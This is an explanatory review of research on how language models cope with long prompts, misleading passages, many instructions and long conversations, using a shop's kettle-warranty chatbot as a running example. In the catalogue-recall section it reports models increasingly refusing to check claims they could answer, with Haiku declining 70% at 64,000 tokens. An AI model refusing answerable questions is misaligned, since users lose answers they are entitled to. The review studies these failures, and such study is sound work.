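The filler was easy to ignore because it was labeled and never varied, and Chen and colleagues left the most expensive models out of this part to save money. Each new review also adds work, because the model has to judge and count it, so the experiment shows that extra work does more harm than extra length. Kutomanov's copying test is consistent with this, since longer texts did harm there but also gave the model more lines to copy. A customer's question about a kettle is different, because the model needs only one entry in the booklet and can ignore the others.

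### One question about a long document

Eliav's experiment is closer to the kettle question. A program generated a catalogue of 8,780 fictional solar systems, guilds and creatures, which no model could have seen in training. Each model received from about 2,000 to 512,000 tokens of the catalogue and answered questions such as "What is the name of the star in the Flasb system?"

Recall began to fall at about 128,000 tokens, though not for every model. Claude Haiku 4.5 dropped to 38% at that length when the catalogue was in plain text, and to 82% to 87% in three other layouts. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 85% to 97% at 256,000 tokens, depending on the layout, and 67% to 87% at 512,000. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored at least 93% even at the longest length tested.

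Other questions contained a false claim. For example, Eliav told the model that the star of Flasb is 500 thousand kilometers wide and asked if that was right, when the catalogue says 412. The models hardly ever agreed with such claims. As the document grew, they increasingly declined to answer:

| Model | 2,000 tokens | 16,000 | 64,000 | 128,000 | 256,000 | 512,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
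| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15% | 6% | 32% | 22% | 58% | 79% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0% | 0% | 0% | 4% | 35% | 25% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 14% | 70% | 90% | – | – |
| Qwen 27B | 1% | 0% | 13% | 36% | – | – |
| Qwen 35B | 4% | 10% | 9% | 15% | – | – |

At 64,000 tokens, Haiku refused 70% of these questions, although it recalled nearly every fact when asked for it directly. Its refusals therefore can't all come from a failure to find facts. Checking a claim against a long document seems to make the model more likely to refuse, but Eliav's results don't show why.

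When Eliav asked for facts that the catalogue doesn't contain, no model invented one in any of 5,760 answers. At 512,000 tokens, three quarters of Sonnet 5's wrong answers in one layout were statements that it had too little information. The same reluctance to answer may partly explain why the models didn't invent facts. If a shop pasted a very long booklet into the prompt, the model might wrongly tell customers that the booklet doesn't cover their kettle, which is bad but less harmful than making up a warranty.

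This test changes the number of entries along with the length, from 34 entries in the shortest version to 8,779 in the longest. The entries all follow a few templates and many share the same values, so thousands of similar entries could cause the decline as easily as the extra tokens could. Zhang and colleagues cite two earlier studies, from 2024 and 2025, in which filler and even blank space lowered accuracy, so length probably does some harm by itself.

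On questions about real software, some scores fell as the prompt got longer and others didn't. Maharaj, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness and Reasoning Fidelity of Large Language Models*, asked 114 questions about large Java projects, with between 32,000 and about a million tokens of code in the prompt. When the models chose from a list of answers, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 78% to 82% at every length, while Llama 3.3 70B fell from 89.5% to 65.8% by 128,000 tokens. When they had to write the answer themselves, Llama stayed just under 60%, and Gemini fell from 64.0% at the shortest length to 53.5% at the longest. Gemini's score rose and fell by more than that in between, so the decline may not mean much.

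### Text that resembles the answer

The content of added text can matter far more than its amount. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) added either a random document, a random earlier conversation or a "hard negative" to questions from 11 existing tests. A hard negative is a passage that a language model wrote to fit the question without helping to answer it. The table gives Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores on four of the tests and its average over all 11.

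| Test | Nothing added | Random document | Random conversation | Hard negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that draw on several documents (MultihopRAG) | 84.0 | 81.0 | 82.8 | 33.0 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 87.7 | 81.3 | 83.3 | 83.2 |
| Retail customer service with tools | 74.8 | 70.4 | 40.0 | 25.2 |
| Social bias (BBQ) | 94.0 | 90.0 | 84.0 | 60.5 |
| Average of 11 tests | 77.8 | 70.8 | 62.5 | 48.0 |

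Hard negatives, which are misleading passages, lowered the average score most for all seven models, but the size of the drop depended heavily on the task. Gemini's score fell by 51 points on questions that draw on several documents and by fewer than five on competition mathematics, where a misleading passage is less likely to suggest a wrong answer. Adding a random conversation did little harm on document questions but nearly halved the customer-service score, perhaps because an old conversation is easy to confuse with the current one.

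The ordering of the three kinds of text is a tendency with exceptions, and it comes from models released in 2025. On the same document questions, DeepSeek-R1 scored 70.0 with nothing added, 63.3 with hard negatives and 41.0 with random documents.

Lee and colleagues report drops of up to 80%, but that figure overstates the typical loss because their averages are harmonic means, which one very low score can greatly lower. The 80% drop was for an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model whose score on the retail task fell to 0.8. With an ordinary average, its loss would be about 45%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's would be 29% rather than 38%.

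In *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models*, Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues (2026) kept both the length and the number of records fixed. Each prompt had 300 short records, totalling about 20,000 tokens, and one question, such as which castle belongs to Stannis Baratheon, a character in a fantasy series. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 made no mistakes when the other records were about unrelated objects or different kinds of facts about the same fictional world.

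When every record had the form "X's castle is Y", Claude's accuracy fell to 88.9% and GPT-4.1's to 96.7%. Surprisingly, accuracy was higher when the records were about relatives with the same surname, at 100% for Claude and 98.3% for GPT-4.1. The comparison is only suggestive, because Claude's lower score comes from four wrong answers out of 36 and about a third of the calls to Claude failed.

Another of their experiments found a far larger effect in Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google. They hid a sentence with a secret code among 50 other sentences and asked for the code. Gemma always found it when the other sentences were ordinary filler or contained a number with a different label, such as "backup code". Then they replaced some of the filler with decoys identical to the true sentence except for the number.

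| Decoys among 50 sentences | Correct answers | Expected from guessing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 67% | 50% |
| 2 | 33% | 33% |
| 3 | 40% | 25% |
| 5 | 7% | 17% |
| 10 | 13% | 9% |
| 20 | 7% | 5% |
| 50 | 0% | 2% |

Ghaffari and colleagues conclude that a couple of confusable decoys cause most of the harm, but each figure comes from 15 trials, so a single answer changes it by almost seven percentage points. The bigger problem is that when decoys differ from the true sentence only in the number, the reader can't tell which number is right. Even a perfect reader would have to guess. The last column gives the success rate of a reader who picks one of the codes at random, and Gemma's results closely match it. The experiment therefore shows what happens when a prompt contradicts itself, but provides little evidence of how well a model resists distraction.

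Decoys can mislead a model even when the prompt identifies the right answer. In a related test, Ghaffari and colleagues put a fact and several decoys into passages from a novel, with enough surrounding story to tell the fact from the decoys. GPT-4o answered all ten questions correctly when the passage had 100 sentences and eight of the ten when it had 300, 500 or 1,000. Each wrong answer was one of the decoys. Stronger models have since become good at such distinctions, judging by GPT-6 Astra's score on OpenAI's test with eight nearly identical requests.

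This makes the single page on toasters more dangerous for the shop than many pages of safety advice. A page left over from last year's kettle booklet would be even worse, because the model might be unable to tell which term applies.

### Steady averages and changed answers

A model's average score can stay the same while many of its answers change. Zhang and colleagues checked for this by asking each question 20 times alone and 20 times after strings of made-up words, using up to 500 questions from each of four tests. The table shows results for five of the eight models on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam. The fourth column gives the average size of the change per question, whether up or down.

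| Model | Correct with nothing added | Change in average | Average size of change per question | Average drop on the worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.2% | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.2% | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 79.0% | +0.2 | 4.8 | 15.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 81.7% | +2.3 | 5.9 | 17.6 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 74.9% | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |

Models answer some questions inconsistently even when the prompt stays the same, which would look like sensitivity to added text. Zhang and colleagues estimated this inconsistency by comparing repeated answers to the bare questions, and subtracted it from the last two columns. The remaining differences are mostly a mixture of gains on some questions and losses on others. DeepSeek V4 Pro's average success rate hardly changed, but the rate fell by about 16 points on the tenth of questions where it lost the most.

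Nobody could have identified those questions in advance. The changes in one model did not correlate with those in another. Questions that a model already answered inconsistently were somewhat more likely to change, but in either direction.

Ten tokens of nonsense were enough to cause some of this instability. For GPT-5.4, the drop on the worst tenth kept growing up to 10,000 tokens, while for GPT-5.5 it levelled off after 100. Content also mattered, as earlier questions and answers from the same exam changed GPT-5.4's results more, on average, than nonsense, web pages or random tokens did.

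Most of these models answered without reasoning, and even a little reasoning made GPT-5.4 much steadier. Changes that cancel out probably matter little to someone who runs a thousand independent questions through a model. They matter more when an agent carries out a long series of steps, because one wrong answer can spoil all the later steps.

### Competition for attention

Ghaffari and colleagues offer a mathematical account of why extra text should hurt performance. When a language model chooses its next word, a process called *attention* scores each earlier piece of the prompt and turns the scores into shares that add up to one. Pieces with larger shares have more influence, so a distractor with a high score takes influence away from the passage that holds the answer.

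Suppose the right passage has a limited score and each distractor's score is random. Let *q* be the chance that a single distractor scores too low to crowd out the right passage. With *N* independent distractors, the chance that none of them does so is *q* to the power *N*. If *a* is the model's accuracy when it can't use the passage, then:

accuracy ≤ *a* + (1 − *a*) × *q*ᴺ

The limit falls as *N* grows, much as in accumulation, because each added piece is another chance for an error. To stay reliable as the prompt grows, the model must give the right passage a bigger lead over the distractors, but the required lead rises slowly, by about 40% between 100 and 10,000 distractors.

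The theory assumes that attention scores are independent and follow a bell curve. In measurements from Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3 8B, the scores did not follow a bell curve, and with 100 distractors they were not independent. The highest distractor score in Llama was within 7% of the theory's estimate. In Gemma, it was close to the estimate with 20 and 100 distractors but about 50% above it with 50.

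Gemma's behavior fits the formula less well. The model found the code every time in these trials, and kept finding it with up to 400 filler sentences, although the formula predicts a decline. Ghaffari and colleagues reply that *N* should count only distractors that score nearly as high as the right passage. That is reasonable, and it would explain why filler has so little effect. But they did not measure this number in their accuracy tests, so the theory can't yet predict which prompts will fail.

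### From an irrelevant sentence to a weaker answer

Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Intrusion Pathway*, traced what irrelevant text does inside five open models. Their running example is the prompt "The capital of Germany is", which should be followed by "Berlin". The model gives each possible next word a raw score and converts these scores into probabilities. Putting "Computers are useful" before the prompt lowers Berlin's score by 1.1. A longer sentence about computers lowers it by 2.3, which cuts Berlin's odds to a tenth against any word whose score stays the same. The false statement that the capital is Munich lowers Berlin's score only slightly more, by 2.6. A true statement about France and Paris raises it by 1.8, apparently because it shows the model what kind of answer to give.

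The account has three steps:

1. The model builds up associations for the words it reads, for "computers" as well as for "Germany". Kukreja and colleagues measured the associations with Germany and found them intact after the irrelevant sentence, so the model has not lost track of the subject.
2. Certain *attention heads*, small components that carry information from one place in the text to another, copy words from the irrelevant sentence to the final position, where the model chooses its next word. To test this, the researchers swapped the content of one source word and kept the attention pattern fixed. What the heads delivered shifted toward the new word.
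3. Other heads, which the paper calls intrusion heads, turn part of their attention from the question to the irrelevant sentence. They then pass on less from the question, and Berlin loses support. The words about computers hardly count against Berlin directly.

The best evidence for the third step comes from an experiment that blocked about ten intrusion heads per model (roughly 1% of all heads) from reading the added context. This recovered 57% of the accuracy lost to distractors, averaged over four tasks that included arithmetic and medical questions. The researchers had chosen the heads on simple factual questions, so the same few heads apparently reduce accuracy on quite different tasks. Blocking 20 heads recovered only 31%, probably because some of the extra heads also read useful context.

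A different intervention replaced the model's entire internal state at the final position with the state from a run without distractors, and recovered 97.6%. That number is less impressive than it looks, because the replacement state already contains much of the answer the model worked out in that run.

On this account, length matters little. Support for the right answer stopped falling at about 50 tokens of irrelevant text, and the drop was the same whether the text came before, inside or after the question. Zhang and colleagues similarly found that just ten tokens of nonsense can change answers.

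However, all five models are small. Four have about 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the fifth is GPT-2 XL, from 2019. None had the later training that makes a model follow instructions or reason at length. One of them, Qwen2.5-7B, gave the right answer a higher score after short unrelated statements than without them.

### Shorter reasoning

Models that reason before they answer can also fail by stopping too soon. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) gave five models 400 olympiad-level mathematics problems, once alone and once after a long excerpt from Shakespeare's plays.

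| Model | Alone: correct | Alone: reasoning tokens | After Shakespeare: correct | After Shakespeare: reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8% | 24,180 | 64.0% | 11,876 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 74.5% | 28,771 | 67.8% | 16,415 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7% | 9,240 | 67.0% | 6,252 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8% | 29,615 | 70.8% | 23,380 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 82.8% | 23,090 | 80.3% | 19,879 |

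With Shakespeare's text added to the prompt, every model reasoned less and solved fewer problems. Models that cut their reasoning by a larger share also lost more accuracy. They rarely mentioned the added text in their reasoning, and when they did, they dismissed it as irrelevant.

On an easier set of problems, Qwen3.5 27B's reasoning became gradually shorter as the added text grew longer. A few hundred tokens of added text shortened the reasoning by 18%, and much longer text shortened it by about half.

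The added text mainly shortens the checking a model does after it reaches a first answer. In Qwen3 32B, another model Rodionov and colleagues examined, the reasoning up to the first candidate answer was 12% shorter with the added text, and the reasoning after it was 36% shorter. They then tested whether the added text itself makes the model stop. They took reasoning the model had written after the Shakespeare passage, removed the last 64 tokens, and had the model write them again with different amounts of Shakespeare in the prompt. The model ended its reasoning within those tokens 21% of the time with no Shakespeare, 26% with 128 tokens of it, and 46% with 16,000. Words that often introduce a second look, such as "wait" and "but", became about half as common. The reasoning up to the cut was identical in every case, so the difference must come from the added text.

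Less checking doesn't always lower accuracy much. Gemini 3 Flash cut its reasoning by 74%, the most in the study, when it answered graduate-level science questions after an unrelated problem in the same conversation, yet it lost less than a point of accuracy. When the same questions followed text from Shakespeare, gpt-oss-120b cut its reasoning by 66% and lost 21 points. When two of the models were given mathematics problems of varying difficulty, they lost accuracy mostly on the medium and hard ones, where a first answer is more likely to be wrong.

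Shortened reasoning also can't be the whole explanation. Rodionov and colleagues report that the extra checks they forced the model to make worked less well when the irrelevant text was present. And most of the models whose answers changed in Zhang and colleagues' experiment weren't reasoning.

Lee and colleagues find that accuracy falls as models reason for longer in prompts with distractors, which seems to be the opposite pattern. This may be partly because harder questions require longer reasoning and produce more errors anyway. The distractors also differ, since a model that reasons for longer can build on more wrong material from a passage written to fit the question, whereas Shakespeare contains nothing it can use in a mathematics problem.

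## Do instructions and context make each other harder to handle?

The shop developer's prompt contains both eight rules to enforce and a nine-page booklet to consult. The developer can work on the rules and the booklet separately if each causes its own mistakes. But if each makes the other harder to handle, a model could pass separate tests of the two and still do badly on the real prompt.

### What a test would have to show

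Imagine that the developer tries four versions of the prompt, with two rules or twelve and with or without the booklet. The same two rules appear in every version, and the developer measures how often answers follow those two. The numbers here are invented:

| | No booklet | With booklet |
|---|---|---|
| 2 rules | 98% | 94% |
| 12 rules | 88% | ? |

The ten extra rules lower the score by 10 points, and the booklet lowers it by 4. If the two effects are separate, the missing score, for the rules and booklet together, should be about 84%. If it turned out to be 65%, the combination would have lowered the score by 19 points more than the sum of the separate losses.

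The all-instructions rate can show a combined effect where there is none. Suppose the booklet lowers the chance of following any rule from 99% to 97%, however many rules there are. With one rule, the share of perfect answers falls by two points. With ten, it falls from 90% to 74%, although the booklet's effect on each rule is the same. A fair test therefore has to measure rules individually or account for how failures add up across rules.

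No published study seems to have run this test with documents as the context. Eliav comes close. Its conclusion describes instruction count and context length as crossed, but it varied them in separate experiments. The essay tasks had up to 160 rules but no long document to consult, and the questions about the long catalogue came without a list of rules.

*AGENTIF* groups its real prompts by length and, separately, by number of instructions. Success falls as either increases, and on prompts of more than 6,000 words almost no answer from any model follows every instruction. But longer prompts usually have more instructions, so two separate groupings can't show whether length and number of instructions each make the other harder to handle.

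### Adding a second task

In *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, Mittal (2026) adds a second task, rather than background text, to each of 90 IFEval prompts. Each original prompt is a request with one format instruction, and code checks whether the whole response follows that instruction.

| Added task | o4-mini | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.1% | 89.3% | 88.9% |
| Trivia question | 82.2% | 83.0% | 87.8% |
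| Multiple-choice exam question | 82.0% | 77.4% | 86.2% |
| One arithmetic problem | 83.6% | 78.5% | 81.9% |
| Three arithmetic problems | 71.1% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| Five arithmetic problems | 66.7% | 72.2% | 70.4% |
| News article to summarize | 77.5% | 78.9% | 86.8% |

Compliance falls by 1 to 19.5 points (the paper's summary gives 2% to 21%). All three models are now old. Harder tasks don't always do more harm, since two of the models did better with three arithmetic problems than with one.

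Every model's performance dropped less with the news article than with the five arithmetic problems, even though the prompt with the article was more than twice as long. The arithmetic required much longer responses, averaging about 1,150 tokens compared with 630 for the article. This fits Chen and colleagues' finding that extra work harms performance more than extra text does.

It is less clear that the models forgot the format instruction, which is how Mittal describes the failures. Many users would be happy with o4-mini's answers to two of the prompts. One prompt asks for exactly three names for a dog as bullet points, then adds an arithmetic problem about balloons. o4-mini gave three names in bullets and used four more bullets for the arithmetic, so the program counted seven bullets and failed the answer. Another prompt asks for a song that ends with "Peace!" and no words after it, followed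 by an article to summarize. o4-mini ended the song correctly and then wrote the summary.

Mittal read 187 responses in which a model got the added task right but broke a format instruction that it had followed without the added task. In 169 of them, according to Mittal's descriptions, the model followed the instruction in only part of the response. Some of these are clear mistakes. For example, DeepSeek was told not to use commas in its response, and it avoided them in a rewritten sentence but used two in its arithmetic. But an unknown share of the measured drop in compliance comes from prompts that don't make clear which parts of the response the instruction covers. One version of the prompt removed this ambiguity, but it also removed the original writing task and ended with a reminder. Compliance in that version was at least 90%.

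### Does a format rule spoil the arithmetic?

Mittal also measured the reverse effect, how a format instruction changes arithmetic accuracy. On single problems, the instruction lowered accuracy from 93.3% to 85.9% for o4-mini, from 87.8% to 84.4% for DeepSeek and from 94.4% to 83.3% for Llama. Mittal also reports that the instruction cut o4-mini's accuracy from 93% to 27%, but that compares one problem without the instruction to three problems with it, so it doesn't isolate the instruction's effect.

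The 27% also doesn't fit a simple explanation based on load, because o4-mini's accuracy with five problems was 54%. The model had 2,048 tokens for its reasoning and response together, which may have been too few. The scoring program also takes the last number in a response as the answer, so it could mark a correct solution wrong if a format instruction puts another number at the end. The loss of 3 to 11 points on single problems is the better estimate, though even that may include some scoring errors. On trivia questions, accuracy hardly changed.

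### The nearest thing to a crossed test

In a smaller experiment in the same paper, Mittal did vary both at once, giving the models one, two, three or five compatible format instructions and zero, one or three arithmetic problems. The table shows how often the responses followed every instruction when there were one or five instructions and zero or three problems.

| Model | 1 instruction, no problems | 1 instruction, 3 problems | 5 instructions, no problems | 5 instructions, 3 problems |
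|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 100% | 97.1% | 55.0% | 32.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 100% | 85.0% | 65.0% | 65.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 100% | 95.0% | 75.0% |

The combined effect appears strong for o4-mini and Llama. The arithmetic lowers o4-mini's score by 3 points with one instruction and by 22.5 with five. Llama's score doesn't drop with one instruction but drops by 20 points with five.

Most of this comes from misses adding up across instructions. If misses are independent, o4-mini's scores with five instructions correspond to a per-instruction rate of 89% without arithmetic and 80% with it, and Llama's to 99% and 94%. Arithmetic therefore lowers the per-instruction rate by 9 points for o4-mini and 5 for Llama, compared with 3 and 0 when there is only one instruction. DeepSeek shows the opposite pattern, losing 15 points with one instruction and none with five. Each score comes from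 only about 20 responses, so one response changes it by five points. Mittal calls the two loads "additive", and the data are too limited to show more than that.

### One rule in a growing file

Coding agents read a file of project rules at the start of each session, and developers worry that agents will miss important rules in a long file. In *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, McMillan (2026) put one easily checked rule into files of 25, 100, 250 and 500 lines. Under the rule, the agent (mostly Claude Sonnet 4.6) had to begin every function it wrote or changed with the comment "// @tracked". Without the rule, no agent added the comment.

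This resembles half of the ideal test, because the scored rule stays the same while the text and conventions around it increase. File length made no detectable difference. The data were at least ten times more likely if length had no effect than if it had an effect, although the experiment had only about a 70% chance of detecting a 10-point change. Adding a second file that told the agent not to put such comments inside functions also made no detectable difference. If extra rules and extra text made each other much harder to handle at this scale, the agent should have followed the scored rule less often. However, the rule was easy, and McMillan did not measure how well the agent followed the rest of the file.

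Compliance did fall as the agent wrote more code. Each additional function lowered the odds of a correct comment by about 5.6% on average, and much of the decline came in the first three or four functions. McMillan noticed this pattern only while analyzing the data, and it was detectable in two of the three tasks that involved many functions. It suggests that a model can become less likely to follow a rule because of what it has written since reading it.

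### Conversations of ten turns and of fifty

A long conversation adds context and often instructions too. Xu and colleagues varied the two separately in COMPLEXIF and found no effect of length between four and ten user turns. Models followed an instruction from the opening turn as often as one given just before the final answer.

Zhu and Yuan (2026), in *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, got a similar result with seven recent models and one instruction that applied throughout the conversation. To pass, an answer had to follow that instruction and deal with the user's latest request. On average, 90.9% of answers passed at turn 3 and 90.0% at turn 12. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged only 62.4% and fell 10 points between those turns, a difference of two or three answers out of about 25 at each turn. The same model leads the program-checked half of COMPLEXIF, so its trouble here may be specific to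 the test.

When a model broke the instruction, Zhu and Yuan went back to the same point in the conversation and asked it to restate the instruction. It could do so in 88.6% of failures. Older models may have had more trouble finding their instructions. Kutomanov describes a 2024 test in which compliance fell from 81% to 64% as requirements accumulated over 20 turns. Repeating all the requirements at the end raised compliance by 22 points.

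In *SEQUOR*, Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) found a much larger effect of length. They took instructions from real chats, such as to be snarky or to use no pronouns, and used them in 50-turn conversations with ten open models and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. A judge model checked every answer, and an answer counted as a success only if it followed all the instructions in force at that turn. The table shows how far success fell between the first turn and the last.

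| Instructions | Average of all models | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|
| One, from the start | 26% | 11–12% |
| Three, from the start | 38% | 25% |
| One at the start, two added later | 63% | 40% |
| Added or replaced at random | 27% | 9% |

According to the paper's introduction, accuracy drops by more than 11% with one instruction and more than 38% with several. The first figure is Gemini's and the second is the average of all the models, so comparing them overstates the difference. Accuracy does drop more with three instructions than with one, both for Gemini and for the average, but the gap is smaller.

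Even that margin doesn't show that instructions and conversation length make each other harder to handle. Assume the percentages are percentage points and Gemini's success with one instruction fell from 95% to 84% (the starting level is a guess). If misses are independent, its success with three instructions would fall from 85.7% to 59.3%. That 26-point loss is close to the measured loss of 25, so the accumulation of independent misses is enough to explain it.

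The timing of instructions seems to matter. Once all three instructions applied, models that had received the second and third later in the conversation did worse than models that had all three from the start. Both groups had the same number of instructions and turns at that point.

### Why the conversation tests disagree

Judge error is unlikely to explain the decline in SEQUOR. To cause the decline, the judge would have had to make more mistakes as the conversation went on. Canaverde and colleagues checked the judge only on single-turn answers, so that check can't rule this out. But in another set of conversations they replaced the instruction every ten turns, and success returned to its first-turn level each time, even at turn 41. A judge that became less accurate in later turns would not have produced that recovery.

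The recovery also shows that a long conversation doesn't by itself stop a model from following an instruction. Success then fell again over the next few turns, often faster than it had at the start. Since this drop happened within ten turns, SEQUOR's longer conversations can't fully explain why it found a decline and COMPLEXIF didn't.

Some models may no longer have had the instruction in their input. When a conversation exceeded a model's maximum input, Canaverde and colleagues cut the oldest turns, which could include the one with the instruction. This can't explain the losses in the last row of the table, where every instruction in force was given within the previous 15 turns. However, more instructions may have been in force at the end of those conversations than at the beginning.

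The results probably disagree partly because the instructions differ in kind. Canaverde and colleagues kept only instructions that models rarely follow unless asked, so a model that drifts back to its usual style soon fails. In the half of COMPLEXIF that is checked by a program, most instructions set exact requirements for form, which models often fail on the first attempt. COMPLEXIF also includes stronger models.

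The tests also differ in who wrote the earlier answers. COMPLEXIF uses fixed answers from a strong model, whereas SEQUOR shows each model its own. Once a model has ignored an instruction a few times in SEQUOR, the conversation contains several examples of ignoring it. Instructions that arrive late have the same disadvantage, because none of the earlier answers was written to follow them. No one has rerun SEQUOR with corrected earlier answers to test whether these examples lead models to keep ignoring instructions.

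### When earlier answers set a bad example

An earlier study, *IHEval* (2025), found that previous turns reduce compliance more when they conflict with the instructions. One previous exchange that didn't conflict lowered compliance with format instructions from 83.5% to 79.6%. With a conflicting exchange, compliance was 68.9% in one setting and 59.5% in another.

*Do as I Say, Not as I Do* (Camassa and Shiller, 2026) measures how many contrary answers it takes to override an instruction. In one version, the user tells the model to answer every question with "USA". The researchers then insert between one and 50 exchanges in which the assistant answers "EU", and ask one more question. In other versions, the model has to write full answers, such as translations into Russian after a series of translations into French. For six of the 13 models, the table shows how often the model followed the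 instruction, averaged over all conversation lengths, and how many contrary answers it took before the model followed it no more than half the time.

| Model | Fixed phrase: average | Fixed phrase: half or less at | Full answers: average | Full answers: half or less at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99% | not within 50 | 70% | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49% | 16 | 67% | 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41% | 8 | 62% | 16 |
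| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 10% | 1 | 57% | 43 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% | 1 | 19% | 2 |
| Qwen3 235B | 1% | 1 | 32% | 6 |

General ability was a poor guide to which models would resist. With fixed phrases, neither scores on a graduate-level science test nor those on IFBench, the instruction-following benchmark, predicted the result. With full answers, models with higher IFBench scores tended to do better (a correlation of 0.55), but 13 models are too few to be sure of that. Llama 3.3 70B, an older open model, resisted far better than Claude Opus 4.6 on fixed phrases, and Camassa and Shiller don't know why.

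Reasoning helped a great deal in the two models tested with and without it. GPT-5.2's average rose from 17% to 64% on fixed phrases (the paper gives both 10% and 17% without reasoning) and from 57% to 92% on full answers. Hermes 4 70B, an open model from Nous Research, rose from 2% to 68% on fixed phrases and from 4% to 60% on full answers. Hermes sometimes reached the instructed answer in its reasoning but then gave the other one.

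The content of the instruction also mattered, at least for some models. Claude Opus 4.6 followed instructions to repeat "The earth is round" or "I love being helpful" an average of 87% of the time, and the reverse instructions 6% of the time.

Some of this may not count as failure. In these conversations the user sees "EU" up to 50 times and keeps asking questions without complaint, so it might be reasonable to infer that the user no longer cares about "USA". *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following* (2026) explores this possibility by replacing the repeated examples with a single sentence and looking at how later text changes the way a model interprets an instruction.

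The fixed phrases are also an extreme case, since no real assistant gives the same one-word answer to 50 questions. In a follow-up with three models, varied answers of a few sentences made the contrary pattern easier to resist, even when the answers were unrelated to the questions. The right-hand columns are the better guide to real conversations, which contain mostly varied answers. Even in those columns, every model except GPT-5.2 fell to half or less within 22 contrary answers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released stronger models, which might resist for longer.

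### How answers fall apart

Most failures in these studies are ordinary answers that break a rule. The clearest cases of incoherence come from tests that require very long answers. Kutomanov describes LongGenBench, which asks models for texts of 16,000 or 32,000 tokens that must meet requirements at particular points. About 45% of the long answers degenerated into repetition, and many were unfinished. Qwen2-72B, an open model from 2024, wrote 94.3% of the required parts at 16,000 tokens and 66.2% at 32,000.

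*On Stable Long-Form Generation* (2026) asked for as many as 500 sections, 100 of which had to meet a specific requirement. No model got more than 40 of those 100 right. Two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1, produced fewer correct sections when asked for 500 than when asked for 200. The models tested were small or older, and the newer ones in Arize's rerun of IFScale can write much longer reports.

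Sometimes a model follows the format but neglects the task. Zhu and Yuan found answers that followed the lasting instruction but only partly dealt with the user's request. In IFScale, some models returned only a list of words, which is another form of this failure. Those models got another try, so the published scores don't reflect it. A program that checks only the format would pass such answers. For the shop, it could pass a reply that has three bullets and the right closing sentence but doesn't say whether the customer will get a new kettle.

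## Does model size help, apart from training and reasoning?

The shop's developer could try to avoid these failures by paying for a larger model. Larger models tend to break fewer rules, but many are also newer, had better training, and reason before they answer. If those differences explain why they break fewer rules, a small model that reasons may follow the shop's rules better than a large one that doesn't.

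### Why models from different makers can't settle it

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the sizes of their leading models. Even published sizes can mislead, because many recent models are a *mixture of experts*, which uses only some of its parameters (the active ones) to produce each token. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has about six times as many total parameters as its gpt-oss-20b, but only about 1.4 times as many active ones (5.1 billion versus 3.6 billion, according to Chen and colleagues).

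Tests also tend to run different makers' models under different settings, and the effect of those settings can look like the advantage of a big model from a leading laboratory. In the main results for COMPLEXIF, Xu and colleagues let the Claude and Gemini models reason but turned reasoning off for every open model except gpt-oss-120b, which doesn't allow it. Claude Opus 4.6 met every program-checked instruction on 31.5% of tasks, and Qwen3.5 27B did so on 22.2%. With reasoning on, the Qwen model scored 37.6%, ahead of Opus, about level with Gemini 3.5 Flash (36.2%) and behind only Gemini 3.1 Pro.

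Training can change a score just as much. Qwen3 32B, Qwen3.5 27B and Qwen3.6 27B are successive Alibaba models of about the same size, and without reasoning they scored 11.9%, 22.2% and 28.8%. That 17-point rise is more than twice the gain from increasing Qwen3.5's size from 4 billion to 27 billion parameters.

### Larger and smaller models of one family

Comparisons within one model family come closest to isolating the effect of size. Xu and colleagues, Chen and colleagues, and Vasileva each tested a smaller and a larger model from at least one family. *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested several families on 420 mathematics problems. Each problem came with one to three instructions, such as to answer in Chinese or use no commas, and a program checked whether the model followed them. In the table, B stands for billion parameters.

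| Family | What the score measures | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | All program-checked instructions met (Xu and colleagues) | 14.8% (4B) | 22.2% (27B) |
| Gemma 4 | The same | 23.5% (12B) | 27.5% (31B) |
| Qwen3.5 | All judged instructions met (Xu and colleagues) | 53.0% (4B) | 63.7% (27B) |
| Gemma 4 | The same | 61.8% (12B) | 65.3% (31B) |
| Llama 3.1 | All instructions met (Vasileva) | 11.6% (70B) | 12.4% (405B) |
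| Qwen3 | All instructions met on mathematics problems (Fu and colleagues) | 27.9% (0.6B) | 43.8% (32B) |
| gpt-oss | Correct totals over many items (Chen and colleagues) | 60.8% (20B) | 68.3% (120B) |

The larger model scores higher in every comparison, but often only slightly. Llama 3.1 405B is nearly six times the size of the 70B model and scores 0.8 points higher, a difference that could be due to chance with about 4,000 prompts. Its per-instruction rate is 46.4%, against 44.6% for the 70B model. Both models failed more than half the time once a prompt had two instructions. They date from 2024, and no one seems to have published a similar comparison of two very large models from the same current family.

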